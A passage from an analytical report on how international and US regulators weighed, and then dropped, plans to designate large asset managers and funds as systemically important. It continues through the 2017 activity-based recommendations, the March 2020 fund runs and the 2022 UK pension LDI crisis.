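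### Clients can change managers without selling

BlackRock repeated the industry's point that clients can switch managers while their assets stay with the same custodian. This is broadly right for separately managed accounts. The OFR agreed that these accounts are typically easy to move, except those with complicated, customised strategies. In turbulent markets, a new manager might not want to take on one of those accounts, or the client might insist on selling the assets before the transfer.

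The argument does not hold for mutual funds, because an investor who leaves one almost always receives cash. Funds rarely use their right to hand over securities instead, so the fund has to find the cash, if necessary by selling. The investor may then put the money in a rival fund that buys much the same bonds, which would offset the sales. But the purchases and sales may not happen at the same time, and in a crisis the investor may prefer to stay in cash.

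### What happened when Bill Gross left PIMCO

PIMCO, owned by Allianz, provided a real-world test months before the second consultation. Bill Gross ran its Total Return Fund, then the largest bond fund in the world. On 26 September 2014 he abruptly resigned and joined a rival, Janus Capital.

The fund was already shrinking when Gross left. It had peaked at $293 billion in April 2013, and investors had withdrawn more than they put in every month since, according to Investment Week's *PIMCO Total Return suffers record $27.5bn outflow in October*. His exit made the withdrawals far larger. Investors withdrew $23.5 billion in September 2014, about 10% of the fund, with the largest daily outflow on the day he resigned, according to Professional Adviser's *Investors pull record $23.5bn from PIMCO Total Return as Gross exits*. An analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *Pimco is losing assets to DoubleLine,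 MetWest, BlackRock and others* (2014) estimated that $20 billion of this left in the last three trading days of the month.

Investors withdrew another $27.5 billion in October, a record for the mutual fund industry, leaving the fund with $170.9 billion. Nearly half of that money left in the first five trading days, according to IBTimes UK's *Pimco Total Return Fund suffers record $27.5bn monthly withdrawals*. The run then slowed by itself, and by the last five days of October the daily outflow was only about a tenth of what it had been just after Gross left.

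It also spread to the rest of the firm. The pension consultant Mercer downgraded five PIMCO funds within days, according to Fortune's *Pimco clients withdraw $23.5 billion after bond king's exit* (2014). Clients withdrew €144.7 billion across PIMCO in the last quarter of 2014 and another €73 billion in the following quarter, according to Fortune's *Outflows from Pimco slowed to a mere €73 billion in 1Q* (2015). The fourth-quarter withdrawals were worth roughly $180 billion at the exchange rates of the time, or around 9% of everything PIMCO managed. Even if the Total Return Fund had lost as much in November and December as it did in October, it would have accounted for less than half of the fourth-quarter total.

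The effect on the bond market is harder to measure. PIMCO said that the fund's main market traded $700 billion of securities a day. By that figure, the $20 billion withdrawn in three days was about 1% of trading in that period, and the fund could have paid part of it from cash. After the designation plan stalled, VoxEU, a website where economists write about their research, published a critique of the plan that said Gross's resignation had "no serious consequences". Its evidence was thin, since it gave no figures for bond prices before and after he left. Still, a serious disruption in such a closely watched market would have been hard to miss.

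PIMCO also had several things in its favour. The Total Return Fund owned a lot of heavily traded bonds, whereas a fund of the same size in emerging market debt would have struggled to find buyers so quickly. Investors were leaving because Gross had left, not because they had lost faith in bonds, and many of them moved to competing bond managers. Fortune's *Pimco seen losing over $100 billion in assets after Gross's exit* (2014) reported that Barclays analysts expected the fund to lose about half of its $200 billion, so other traders at least had warning that it might be selling.

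The IMF's *Brand Name Effects* (2015) looked for the same pattern at other large managers. It counted a flagship fund as in trouble if its outflows were at least 10 percentage points above those of the median fund with similar aims. It found 18 such events and compared the manager's other funds with similar funds elsewhere. The manager's other funds did significantly worse at attracting or keeping money in ten cases, did better in three, and showed no clear difference in five. The paper described the effect as present but weak.

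The claim that one fund's troubles stay in that fund is therefore usually wrong. But PIMCO's clients withdrew an enormous amount of money without causing any obvious crisis, which weakens the argument that a manager should be designated because its clients might all leave.

### Size and risk

The ICI accused the FSB of placing "undue emphasis on the size of a fund". It found nine sovereign wealth and pension funds that were larger than the world's largest regulated fund, and another 26 with more than $100 billion. The FSB was considering exempting all of them. The ICI did not want regulators to designate these investors either, but it was reasonable to ask why the FSB gave size so much more weight for mutual funds than for pension funds.

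BlackRock's examples were more damaging because they came from markets that already worried regulators. The largest mutual fund investing in bank loans, which can be slow to sell, had about $16 billion in assets. The largest emerging market debt funds were also below the proposed thresholds. The firms most likely to run highly leveraged separate accounts were small specialists managing far less than $1 trillion.

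The best-known evidence on size comes from the IMF's *Contribution to Systemic Risk by Mutual Funds* (2015), which covered about 1,500 large funds from January 2000 to November 2014. It used a measure called conditional value-at-risk, or CoVaR. Value-at-risk is a loss that an investment exceeds only in its worst weeks, here the worst 5%. CoVaR is the same figure for the whole financial system, calculated on the assumption that a particular fund is in a given condition. A fund's contribution to systemic risk is the difference between two such figures:

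contribution = system's CoVaR when the fund is in distress − system's CoVaR when the fund is having a normal week

Suppose the system's bad-week loss is 4% when a fund is performing normally and 6% when the fund is in distress. The fund's contribution is then two percentage points. The IMF counted bank shares, insurance shares and the mutual funds themselves as the system.

Larger funds tended to contribute more to systemic risk, but a fund's investments mattered more than its size. The size of the company managing the fund made almost no difference. BlackRock quoted the IMF's conclusion that regulators should pay attention to products and activities. A separate study described by Asia Pathways, which used a larger sample of international funds from 2000 to 2011, reached similar results.

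The industry disagreed about the quality of this work. While BlackRock cited the IMF chapter, the ICI published a series of attacks on it. Plantier (2015), in *The IMF on Asset Management*, complained of data errors and results that did not hold up under statistical scrutiny.

A better reason for caution is that CoVaR, as the IMF acknowledged, cannot distinguish a fund that causes trouble from one that loses value in the same bad weeks as the rest of the system. If a recession hits both bank shares and a stock fund, the fund will score highly even if it never sells a share. This could explain much of the finding that investment focus matters, because some kinds of asset move more closely with the system than others.

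The result for managers has a different weakness. The IMF averaged the contributions of all the sampled funds that each company managed. That average shows whether a typical BlackRock fund is riskier than a typical fund at a smaller firm, but not what would happen if all of BlackRock's funds sold at the same time. A $1 trillion threshold for managers was meant to address the risk of such a simultaneous sale.

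Even so, the case against a simple size threshold is strong. The IMF's evidence on concentrated bond ownership suggests that regulators should look at a fund's size relative to the market it trades in. A $400 billion fund that holds shares in large American companies may be less of a concern than a $15 billion fund that owns a large part of a thinly traded market. The FSB's proposed exemption for funds that did not dominate their markets was a step in this direction, but it applied only to funds above the size threshold, so it could not bring in a smaller fund that did dominate its market.

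### Who would pay for designation

The ICI warned that designating a fund would raise costs for its investors and lower their returns. Investors could avoid this by moving to a similar fund that was not designated. BlackRock thought money might also move into a designated fund, if investors took designation as a sign of safety. In both cases, it argued, the risk would shift to another part of the market without shrinking.

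No one could test this prediction, because the FSB had not decided what designated funds would have to do. Designation raises a bank's costs too, but those costs partly offset the benefit of borrowing cheaply because lenders expect a rescue. An ordinary mutual fund has no such subsidy. Its investors already bear its losses, so a capital requirement would make them pay for a guarantee they do not have.

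Haldane also thought capital requirements were probably the wrong tool for firms with almost no debt, and that minimum holdings of easily sold assets or limits on withdrawals might work better. The ICI's president, quoted in *ICI Response to Bank of England Haldane Speech on Asset Management* (McNamee, 2014), welcomed the remark about capital but said the problems Haldane described were "not recognizable" in US mutual funds. A law review note, *Systemically Important Asset Managers*, also concluded that bank-style supervision was a poor fit. It suggested that FSOC gather information and coordinate, and leave the rules to each industry's existing regulators.

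If the duties concerned liquidity instead, investors might still move, but they might also move in response to rules that apply to every mutual fund. BlackRock argued that requiring every mutual fund to hold a cash reserve would reduce returns and drive large investors into separate accounts. The same reasoning would count against almost any costly rule that does not cover every kind of investor.

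Competition can also make it hard for funds to protect themselves without a rule. The IMF found that charging investors a fee to leave reduced withdrawals after poor performance, especially from emerging market bond funds. But competition had driven these fees down for about 15 years, and a manager that raised them on its own would risk losing customers. Requiring the fees at all similar funds would remove that disadvantage, whereas requiring them only at a designated fund would make it worse.

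### Herding across many funds

BlackRock's last major objection was that designating one firm cannot stop many firms from doing the same thing. It emphasised that pension funds, insurers and other owners decide how much to put into shares, bonds or emerging markets, and that managers mostly carry out those decisions. The IMF estimated that owners managed 60% of financial assets themselves, while McKinsey, a consultancy, estimated about 75%.

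Much of Haldane's evidence supports this. He was more worried about institutions moving together than about a single failing manager, and most of his examples were pension funds and insurers. Accounting and solvency rules can push them all to sell risky assets after prices fall and buy safe bonds. Bank of England research found that purchases by British pension funds had lowered the yield on 20-year inflation-linked government debt by about 1.65 percentage points between 1990 and 2010. During the financial crisis, the best-funded British pension schemes halved the share of their money in equities, although they could most easily have afforded to buy while prices were low.

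Managers also do some herding. Investors often judge them against competitors or an index, so a manager who holds something different risks looking foolish. The IMF measured whether US mutual funds tended to buy or sell the same securities in the same quarter, after allowing for their overall trading. It found that herding had become more common in US shares and corporate bonds, and that funds for ordinary savers herded more than funds for institutions. Herding was most pronounced in emerging market assets and risky bonds, which are also among the hardest to sell. In *The IMF on Asset Management*, ICI economist Collins (2015) disputed the IMF's treatment of herding. The IMF accepted that its measure could not show whether funds were copying one another or reacting to the same news.

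Designation might have helped with one kind of herding. The OFR noted that many separate accounts are near copies of a fund run by the same manager. If the manager changes its mind about an investment, the fund and all the copies may trade together. A regulator would have to look at the whole firm to see this. But the OFR had too little data on separate accounts to know whether any manager's combined positions were large enough to matter.

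### What remained of the case for designation

The VoxEU critique proposed a useful way to decide when a fund or manager is responsible for a risk, which is to consider what its investors would do if they owned the same assets directly. If they would sell at the same time anyway, regulating the manager will achieve little. But a fund adds risk if it gives investors leverage they could not get for themselves, or leads them to believe that they can always get cash quickly from assets that are slow to sell.

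By this standard, the managers had the stronger argument about designating managers. Clients own the assets, they can usually move a separate account without selling, and PIMCO survived the loss of its most famous employee without any evident damage to the wider market. PIMCO's experience cannot rule out that clients might desert a firm the size of BlackRock during a wider crisis, when few others want to buy. But nobody had shown that this was likely, or explained how designating the firm would prevent it.

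The arguments about leverage and size are good reasons to reject a threshold based only on assets, but they don't rule out designating a highly leveraged fund or one that dominates a thinly traded market. BlackRock came close to conceding this for highly leveraged funds. A plan limited to these two kinds of fund would have covered far fewer of the industry's customers and would probably have met less resistance.

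Herding and the incentive to withdraw first are real problems, but designation would mostly not have solved them, because they come from practices that many funds share. The argument about costs to investors also supports common rules, as long as they apply widely enough that investors cannot easily avoid them by moving their money. BlackRock's own proposals included stress tests of funds' liquidity, more tools for handling withdrawals and a consistent definition of leverage. It had a commercial reason to prefer these measures, since they would also bind its competitors, but most of the evidence on this point supported its position.

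## How regulators dropped the plan in 2015

The FSB received most of the industry's objections in the spring of 2014 and still issued a broader proposal a year later. The plan stalled only when IOSCO, which had helped to write it, asked for a review of the industry's activities first. American regulators had made much the same choice the summer before.

### Washington turns to activities

In 2013 FSOC discussed whether to designate BlackRock and Fidelity, according to Bloomberg's *Yellen Urged to Steer Global Regulators From Too-Big-to-Fail Tag*. A designation needs a two-thirds majority, or seven of the council's ten votes, including the Treasury Secretary's. The SEC, which regulates asset managers, has one vote and could not block a designation alone. But Financial Planning's *SEC Fights Back Against Asset Manager 'SIFI' Label* pointed out that FSOC had not faced this situation before,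 because the insurers it had designated had no federal regulator to speak up for them.

In May 2014 a senior Treasury official said the industry was overreacting. Days later the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told an ICI conference, "I don't think you are overreacting to the process". She also said that FSOC needed more expertise in capital markets before deciding anything, since most of its members were banking regulators.

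Some of her colleagues were much ruder. In a 2014 speech, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar recited a list of insulting names for FSOC, including "The Dodd-Frank Politburo", a reference to the law that created the council. The political scientist Walter James recounts this in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, his study of American regulation after the crisis. The commissioners were partly defending their own authority. A designated manager would come under Federal Reserve supervision, and the chair was the only SEC commissioner with a vote on designation.

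Congress was also unfriendly. Five senators from both parties wrote to Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary and chairman of FSOC, complaining that the Office of Financial Research had mischaracterised the industry. The Senate passed a bill to spare designated non-banks from bank capital standards, one of the managers' main fears, but the House had not yet acted on it.

FSOC held a public conference on asset management on 19 May 2014. On 31 July it met in private and told its staff to do "a more focused analysis of industry-wide products and activities", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting July 31, 2014* (2014). It did not rule out designating a manager, and its minutes describe the assessment as also covering "firm-specific risks". But from then on the staff worked on activities, and in December the council asked for public comment on the industry's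 products and activities.

FSOC had a recent example of how this could work. In 2012 it had used its legal powers to propose money market fund reforms to the SEC. The SEC proposed its own version in 2013 and adopted it on 23 July 2014, eight days before the council's meeting.

### The second proposal and the appeals to Washington

The FSB seemed to be retreating too. In 2014 the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Asset managers cheer FSB retreat on Sifi plans* that the FSB was dropping its first proposal and would consult again by the end of the year. But the new version, published on 4 March 2015, included a test for managers as well as funds.

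The timing annoyed the American industry almost as much as the content. FSOC was still collecting comments, due on 25 March, on whether asset management posed any risk to financial stability. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC belonged to both FSOC and the FSB. Since the FSB decides by consensus, none of the three can have insisted on stopping the proposal. They may have wanted to keep designation available, or seen no harm in asking for comments on a method.

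The industry then focused on these American members. On 1 April the asset management arm of the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body for brokers, banks and asset managers, wrote to the heads of the three agencies and of the US derivatives regulator, and copied in the other six voting members of FSOC. SIFMA (2015) called the proposal "irredeemably flawed" and asked the officials to oppose it and any similar attempt later. If that failed, SIFMA wanted FSOC to refuse to designate any fund or manager under American law.

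FSOC had already stated in published guidance that FSB decisions did not determine its own, but SIFMA was not reassured. It cited a newspaper article quoting a memo in which Mark Carney, the FSB's chair, had told members to give FSB decisions "full, consistent and prompt implementation".

Stevens, the ICI's president, had the same worry. On 28 May he wrote to Lew, White and Janet Yellen, the chair of the Federal Reserve, warning that the FSB's process could pressure FSOC to extend the Federal Reserve's reach. As Bloomberg reported, he noted that Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, had a leading role in the FSB's work on asset managers. Tarullo chaired the committee that oversaw that work.

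Nearly all the candidates were American, which helped the lobbyists. In his testimony to Congress, *The Financial Stability Board's Implications for US Growth and Competitiveness*, Stevens (2016) said that the January 2014 thresholds would have automatically selected 14 funds for assessment, all from the United States. The industry could therefore argue that under the plan foreign central bankers would raise costs for American savers, and take that complaint to officials with seats on the FSB.

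Much of this lobbying was public and in writing. Firms and trade bodies wrote to officials, submitted formal comments, published research and testified to Congress. After the May 2014 conference, SIFMA and a group representing institutional investors sent the Treasury their own summary of the discussion.

### IOSCO breaks ranks

IOSCO's board met in London in June 2015 and announced on 17 June that an international review of the whole industry's activities and products should "take precedence" over work on methods for identifying systemic managers and funds. Work on those methods "should be reassessed" after the review (IOSCO, *Meeting The Challenges Of A New Financial World*, 2015). The reassessment could lead to a better method or to none, so IOSCO was no longer committed to completing one.

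IOSCO's chairman, Greg Medcraft, who also ran Australia's securities regulator, explained the decision in Washington five days later. Medcraft (2015), in *IOSCO and the international reform agenda for financial markets*, said that international regulators might have been too quick to see danger in market-based finance and had borrowed their remedies from bank supervision. He wanted evidence from what regulators were seeing in markets, not from academic papers about the distant past. He was not convinced that size alone made asset managers dangerous, and he found the industry's recent commentary on this point "compelling".

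His argument about size was sound, but he went too far when he said that mutual fund investors "do not rush to redeem". PIMCO's clients had rushed to redeem nine months earlier. Investors had also rushed to withdraw from money market funds in 2008, and the government had intervened to support the funds.

Medcraft told reporters that he had discussed the change with Carney, who "understood what we're saying", and promised "a more assertive IOSCO", according to American Banker. Karen Petrou, the managing partner of Federal Financial Analytics, thought this might be the first time since 2008 that the financial industry had defeated a major reform. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, did not see a dramatic change, because IOSCO had not ruled out designation. The wording did leave that option open, but regulators went on to abandon the plan,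 as Petrou had thought they might.

### A postponement that never ended

The FSB followed on 30 July 2015, according to Central Banking's *FSB holds fire on non-bank G-Sifi designation amid backlash*. It announced that it had "decided to wait to finalise" the methods until it had completed its own review of asset management activities, which it had begun in March. The FSB (2015) planned to discuss its first findings in September, develop any recommendations on activities by spring 2016, and then finish the method for funds and managers with IOSCO.

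The delay also shifted the method's focus to "any residual entity-based sources of systemic risk" that market-wide rules could not deal with effectively. A regulator who wanted to designate a fund would therefore first have to explain why a rule for all funds was not enough. The FSB also held back its nearly finished methods for brokers and finance companies, although most comments had been about funds and managers.

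The industry kept lobbying. SIFMA welcomed the delay but asked the FSB to end its work on individual managers and funds, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *Financial Stability Board to Go Slow on Risk Analysis of Investment Funds* (2015). In September 2016, Stevens asked Congress to push for IOSCO to take over further work on asset management activities and for securities and insurance regulators to have an equal role with banking regulators in the FSB.

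In its January recommendations on activities, the FSB (2017) repeated that it would return to any remaining risks from individual firms. The Investment Company Institute said it remained concerned about this. Even if the FSB had gone ahead, the United States might not have cooperated. The law firm Dechert noted in *Financial Stability Board Issues Activities-Based Recommendations for the Global Asset Management Industry* that Republicans in Congress had already declared that the FSB had no binding authority in the United States.

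The FSB formally ended its designation of insurers, but it seems never to have formally closed this project. In October 2025 it wrote only that the proposed method "has not been pursued further". In principle, it could take up the method again.

### Why the regulators changed course

One explanation focuses on how BlackRock presented itself. *Shape-shifters, chameleons and recognitional politics* (Macartney, Pape and Watson, *Economy and Society*, 2024) examines the firm's statements from 2008 to 2018. It identifies over 100 publications and 17 consultation responses, compared with just over 40 policy papers on the subject from the Federal Reserve, FSB, FSOC, IOSCO and SEC combined.

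The three authors argue that BlackRock influenced what kind of business regulators thought it was, which they call "recognitional politics". They do not think it captured its regulators, in the sense of getting them to serve the industry they were supposed to control. BlackRock kept telling banking regulators that it was not a bank and, later, that it was not a "shadow bank" either, meaning a firm outside the banking system that takes similar risks. It presented itself to securities regulators as a normal part of the markets they already supervised.

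Some evidence suggests that regulators absorbed these arguments. FSOC acknowledged in 2016 that participants in its May 2014 conference had helped shape its approach. In 2017 the FSB emphasised that managers usually act as agents for their clients, as BlackRock had long insisted.

But it is hard to tell how much of this BlackRock's campaign caused. The number of publications measures only the effort BlackRock made. The Office of Financial Research had suggested looking at activities in September 2013, before the FSB published its plan. The FSB's first version already assessed funds separately from their managers. After a year of hearing that managers were nothing like banks, the FSB added a test for managers. Macartney and colleagues themselves describe IOSCO's statement as decisive, and the securities regulators it represents needed less persuading than anyone that a fund manager was not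 a bank.

That points to a second explanation, rivalry between banking and securities regulators. Banking regulators try to keep firms from failing. Securities regulators expect some investments to go badly, and mostly try to ensure that investors are treated honestly and know the risks. If rivalry mattered, we would expect officials to have divided by agency, even when they had the same evidence.

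The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and hosts the FSB's secretariat, published its annual report on 28 June 2015, eleven days after IOSCO's statement. The report warned that a single large manager's decisions could set off flows of money with effects across the financial system. Stevens quoted the passage with disapproval, and also told Congress that the FSB changed course only after IOSCO had gone public.

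Tarullo, a central banker, fits this pattern less neatly, because he took the risk seriously but doubted that designation was the remedy. He warned in January 2015 that forced sales by asset managers could be dangerous in a crisis. But in early June, before IOSCO's board met, he said that any new American rules for the industry would "almost surely" cover activities instead of designating individual firms.

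James, who interviewed 17 officials in the US government, its regulatory agencies and international organisations, puts more weight on regulators' beliefs and reputations. SEC officials generally trusted markets to work well when investors had good information. The outcry over the 2013 study hurt FSOC's reputation for expertise and probably improved the SEC's. James says the SEC changed its mind after 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds swung wildly. It then proposed rules on funds' liquidity and use of derivatives, and the industry largely accepted them.

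James explains well why the SEC resisted FSOC, but this episode came too late to explain the FSB's decision in July. The SEC's change may also have been less sudden than he suggests, since the agency was already drafting a plan for closer oversight of asset managers in mid-2014, when FSOC was considering whether to bring in the Federal Reserve. An agency that wanted to keep the industry to itself would have had good reason to draft such a plan.

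The managers had the better argument against designating managers, but their case was weaker for highly leveraged funds. If the merits alone had decided the matter, the FSB might have dropped the test for managers, kept a narrow one for leveraged funds and finished its methods for brokers and finance companies, but it postponed everything. The lack of evidence still mattered a great deal, because it gave securities regulators a respectable reason to object.

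Insurers, like asset managers, had money, lawyers and serious arguments, but they had no federal regulator of their own. FSOC designated some of them despite the objections of its own member with insurance expertise. MetLife sued, and a federal court rescinded its designation in March 2016. The court found that FSOC had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to serious financial trouble and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The comparison is imperfect, since an insurer owes money to its policyholders and a fund manager mostly invests other people's. Still, it suggests that the SEC's support spared asset managers from having to fight designation in court, as MetLife did.

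Records of the private discussions at the FSB and IOSCO in early 2015 would help separate these accounts. If American officials asked for a delay before the London meeting, the letters to Washington may have mattered more than the public sequence of events suggests. If board members mostly argued about data, the merits of the arguments explain more of the outcome. For now, the most likely explanation is that a split between regulators stopped the plan, while the industry supplied many of the arguments against it and thin evidence made those arguments hard to answer. There is little sign that the industry had captured the regulators outright. Medcraft had spent more than 20 years at the French bank Société Générale, but his views were close to those of most SEC commissioners and are what one would expect from a securities regulator.

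Several conditions made the defeat possible:

1. The FSB's plan was soft law, meaning that it had no legal force. The FSB needed consensus to adopt it and national regulators to apply it, so opponents only had to persuade a few authorities to hold back.
2. Most of the likely targets were in one country. By winning over officials in Washington, the industry could undermine a plan meant for the whole world.
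3. The FSB had not decided what designation would involve. Firms could assume the worst, and the FSB could not show that the benefits would justify the costs.
4. Regulators disagreed among themselves. This was probably the most important condition, because the objections carried more weight when they came from the officials who knew the industry best.
5. The evidence was thin and disputed. Opponents did not have to prove that large funds were safe, only that the FSB had not shown them to be dangerous.
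6. An alternative was ready. A review of activities allowed regulators to back away from designation while still doing something about the risks.
7. The industry was united. The largest managers and their trade bodies asked for the same alternative, so officials could adopt it without favouring one firm over another.
8. Delay was easy. The FSB had planned to finish the methods by the end of 2015, but nothing happened if it missed that date, and it never had to announce that it had given up.

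## The 2017 recommendations on fund activities and their record since

Regulators had chosen to review asset management activities rather than designate firms, and that review ended on 12 January 2017, when the FSB published 14 recommendations. The FSB acknowledged that open-ended funds had generally not threatened financial stability in recent periods of stress, but it saw a growing risk because the industry was getting larger and funds were buying more assets that are hard to sell. It offered little more evidence for the recommendations than it had for designation, but they met far less resistance because they named no firms and left the details to national regulators.

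### What the recommendations asked for

Twelve of the 14 recommendations dealt with liquidity mismatch or leverage, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's guide *Addressing Structural Vulnerabilities from Asset Management Activities* (2017). The FSB directed them at national regulators and IOSCO, and none applied directly to a fund or manager.

Under the nine recommendations on liquidity, regulators were to collect data on how quickly funds could sell their assets, and to check that investors knew enough about this. They were also to require or advise funds to hold assets that suited their redemption terms and to run their own stress tests. Funds were to have access to swing pricing, redemption fees and similar tools, which reduce the advantage of redeeming before other investors. For emergencies, regulators were to ask for clear procedures on measures such as gates, and some might order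 a fund to use them. The last recommendation on liquidity was to consider stress tests of the whole system, simulating many funds and other investors selling together. This came closest to addressing the herding problem, but after hearing from the industry the FSB emphasised that such tests were still exploratory.

The three recommendations on leverage mostly concerned measurement. IOSCO was to develop consistent measures, which included deciding how far funds could subtract hedges, a question the FSB had failed to settle in its designation proposals. National regulators were to collect the data, monitor funds with no leverage limit and "take action when appropriate". IOSCO would then collect totals by country or region.

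The only recommendation on managers' operations was that regulators should expect managers to have plans for continuing their business in a crisis and for transferring clients' accounts to another firm. The industry had argued that clients could easily change managers, and the recommendation would have made managers prepare for such changes.

The final recommendation concerned managers' promises to cover clients' losses on securities lending. Regulators were to monitor these promises and, if they found a serious risk, confirm that the managers could pay. Few managers made such promises, but as Clifford Chance noted, the FSB thought the exposures could be as large as those of some global systemically important banks.

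The recommendations set no leverage limit or minimum amount of cash, and they did not define when a fund was too illiquid to offer daily withdrawals. A country could follow most of them by reviewing its existing rules and deciding they were good enough.

### The promise to return to individual firms

Central Banking's *FSB finalises recommended action on asset management risks* reports that the FSB would not take its promised second look at individual managers and funds until 2019, after IOSCO's deadline for the leverage measures. IOSCO finished its leverage framework in December 2019, a year late. Three months later, regulators had more urgent work because of the pandemic. The FSB seems never to have published an assessment of which firm-level risks remained, so it never had to say whether its condition for returning to designation had been met.

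The 2017 recommendations did not cover pension funds or sovereign wealth funds, because the FSB thought the designation project was a better place to assess them. But that project was on hold, and its last draft had leaned towards exempting both. IPE, a pensions magazine, took the FSB's comments as a hint that it might yet treat pension funds as systemically important. The FSB did not do so, and in 2022 British pension funds were at the centre of a crisis.

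### The first rules

IOSCO issued its liquidity guidance in February 2018. Under its leverage framework, which followed in 2019, regulators first use simple measures of exposure to pick out funds that might be risky, then examine those funds more closely. These steps closely resemble the materiality threshold and detailed assessment in the designation plan, but they do not produce a public list.

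In the United States, the SEC had already adopted or proposed rules on many of the same subjects, as Dechert pointed out. Its 2016 liquidity rule made mutual funds sort their assets into four groups by how quickly they could sell them, hold a minimum of highly liquid assets, which funds generally set themselves, and limit illiquid assets to 15% of the total. In 2018 the SEC abandoned a plan to publish a summary of each fund's classifications, after the industry argued that the summaries would confuse investors.

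The SEC took longer to adopt a rule on derivatives. Its 2015 proposal would have capped most funds' exposure at 150% of net assets. The final rule, adopted in October 2020, instead limits the value-at-risk of most funds that use derivatives heavily to twice that of a comparison portfolio. For example, if an index has a 1% chance of losing more than 8% in 20 trading days, a fund compared with it can take on enough risk to have a 1% chance of losing more than 16%.

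This limit gives funds credit for hedging, which gross exposure does not. But value-at-risk usually depends on recent price movements, so a quiet market can make a dangerous position look safe. The FSB had struggled with the same choice between gross exposure and value-at-risk in 2014, and the SEC settled it in a way the industry found easier to accept.

### The run on bond and money market funds in March 2020

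Tarullo, who oversaw the FSB's work on the recommendations, predicted that they would "better prepare asset managers and funds for future stress events." Their first serious test came in March 2020, when the pandemic caused a worldwide rush for cash.

Investors withdrew roughly $250 billion from US bond mutual funds that month, about 5% of the funds' assets. That was around nine times what they had withdrawn from PIMCO's Total Return Fund in its worst month, and far fewer buyers were available. The run was even faster at institutional prime money market funds, which lend for short periods to banks and companies on behalf of large investors. Investors withdrew about 30% of those funds' assets, or some $100 billion, in two weeks.

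The Federal Reserve stopped both runs. On 18 March it offered to lend to banks that bought assets from money market funds, and these loans soon exceeded $50 billion. On 23 March it promised to buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before. The programmes could eventually buy up to $750 billion of bonds but bought only about $14 billion, because the promise itself brought buyers back. The Federal Reserve also bought around $1 trillion of US government bonds in about a month, while hedge funds, mutual funds and foreign investors were selling them.

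US bond funds kept paying investors who left, and the industry has reasonably called this a success. But the rescue came so quickly that nobody knows how long the funds could have kept paying without it.

The new tools made little difference in the United States. Mutual funds had been allowed to use swing pricing since 2018, but none did. A fund must know how much money investors are withdrawing before it can adjust that day's price, and American brokers often send in their customers' orders after the fund has calculated it. Many European funds receive orders earlier, and they used swing pricing widely in March 2020.

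An existing activity-based rule probably made the run on money market funds worse. Under the SEC's 2014 reform, a prime fund could charge a fee or block withdrawals if the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total assets. Investors could see this figure every day. As a fund approached 30%, they had a strong reason to withdraw their money before it could impose these restrictions, and funds near the threshold had larger withdrawals.

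Designating individual managers would have done little about any of this. Institutional prime funds open to outside investors held only about $330 billion in total, so probably few, if any, would have reached the FSB's $100 billion threshold. Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon, both already on the list of systemic banks, had to buy assets from their own money market funds. Their designation had not prevented the withdrawals, although it may have left them better able to help.

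A few bond funds were large enough to qualify, but investors were leaving bond funds of every size. If regulators had made only the largest hold more cash, investors in the others would have had the same reason to run. The Federal Reserve hired BlackRock to run its corporate bond purchases, which suggests that the firm's services were hard to replace. That was one of the FSB's grounds for assessing managers, but BlackRock was not in trouble.

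The argument for designation is stronger for the hedge funds that were selling government bonds. Many used the basis trade, in which a fund buys a government bond, sells a futures contract on it and profits from the difference in price, which is so small that the trade is only worthwhile with a great deal of borrowed money. When volatility rose, funds had to post more collateral, and some sold their bonds to get it. The FSB's $400 billion exposure threshold might have covered some of the largest of these funds, and a supervisor could have limited their borrowing. Requiring a minimum amount of collateral for every such loan would have limited borrowing by all of these funds, including any that stayed just below the threshold.

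### What changed after the run

The experience led the FSB to make its liquidity advice more specific. In December 2023 it revised the 2017 recommendations to sort funds by how liquid their assets are. A fund with more than half its assets in liquid investments can offer daily withdrawals. One that mainly holds less liquid assets should charge departing investors the cost of their withdrawals, or offer withdrawals less often. A fund with 30% or more in illiquid assets should offer less frequent withdrawals or require long notice periods. IOSCO issued matching guidance, and in May 2025 it revised its 2018 recommendations.

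In November 2022 the SEC tried to go further by proposing compulsory swing pricing for most mutual funds, with an earlier deadline for orders so that funds could calculate the adjustment. It also proposed that funds hold at least 10% of their assets in highly liquid form. Fund managers and their trade bodies opposed the plan, arguing that savers in workplace pension plans would have to place their orders hours before other investors. In August 2024 the SEC adopted changes to funds' reporting but none of these measures. It later delayed most of the reporting changes until at least late 2027.

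These companies had told regulators in 2015 that better tools for handling withdrawals were an alternative to designation. They had not promised to accept every such tool, and the objection about pension savers was serious. Still, the SEC had adopted its 2016 liquidity rule while the managers faced a real prospect of designation, and by 2022 that prospect had almost gone. The timing is consistent with the threat having made them more cooperative, but does not prove it.

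The SEC did adopt new rules for money market funds in 2023. It raised the minimum share of assets that funds must be able to turn into cash within a week from 30% to 50%, and removed the link between the old 30% line and a fund's power to block withdrawals. It also required institutional prime funds to charge a fee on days of heavy withdrawals, in place of the swing pricing it had proposed.

### Pension funds and the 2022 gilt crisis

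When interest rates fall, a pension scheme that has promised fixed pensions needs more money today, because its investments will earn less before the pensions are due. Many British schemes protect themselves with liability-driven investment (LDI), which means holding assets that rise in value when rates fall, mostly UK government bonds (gilts). Schemes that also wanted to own shares often bought their gilts partly with borrowed money.

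Suppose an LDI fund takes £100 million from pension schemes, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of long-term gilts. These lose about 20% of their value when their yield, the annual return that buyers demand, rises by one percentage point. The fund then loses £60 million. The rise it can survive is its yield buffer:

yield buffer = investors' money ÷ (value of gilts × share lost per percentage point)

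Here that rise in yields is 100 ÷ (300 × 0.2), or about 1.7 percentage points. Well before yields rise that far, the lenders will ask for more collateral, and the fund will have to get cash from the pension schemes or sell gilts.

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in four trading days. LDI funds started selling gilts, which pushed yields up further and led to more demands for collateral. Market participants told the Bank of England that funds might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts quickly. Trading in those gilts had averaged about £12 billion a day.

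The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts between 28 September and 14 October, which gave pension schemes time to send cash to their LDI funds. The worst problems were in pooled funds, which served many small schemes and made up only around 10–15% of the LDI market. A large scheme with its own account could usually send cash within days, but a pooled fund had to collect cash from all its investors, some of whose trustees rarely met.

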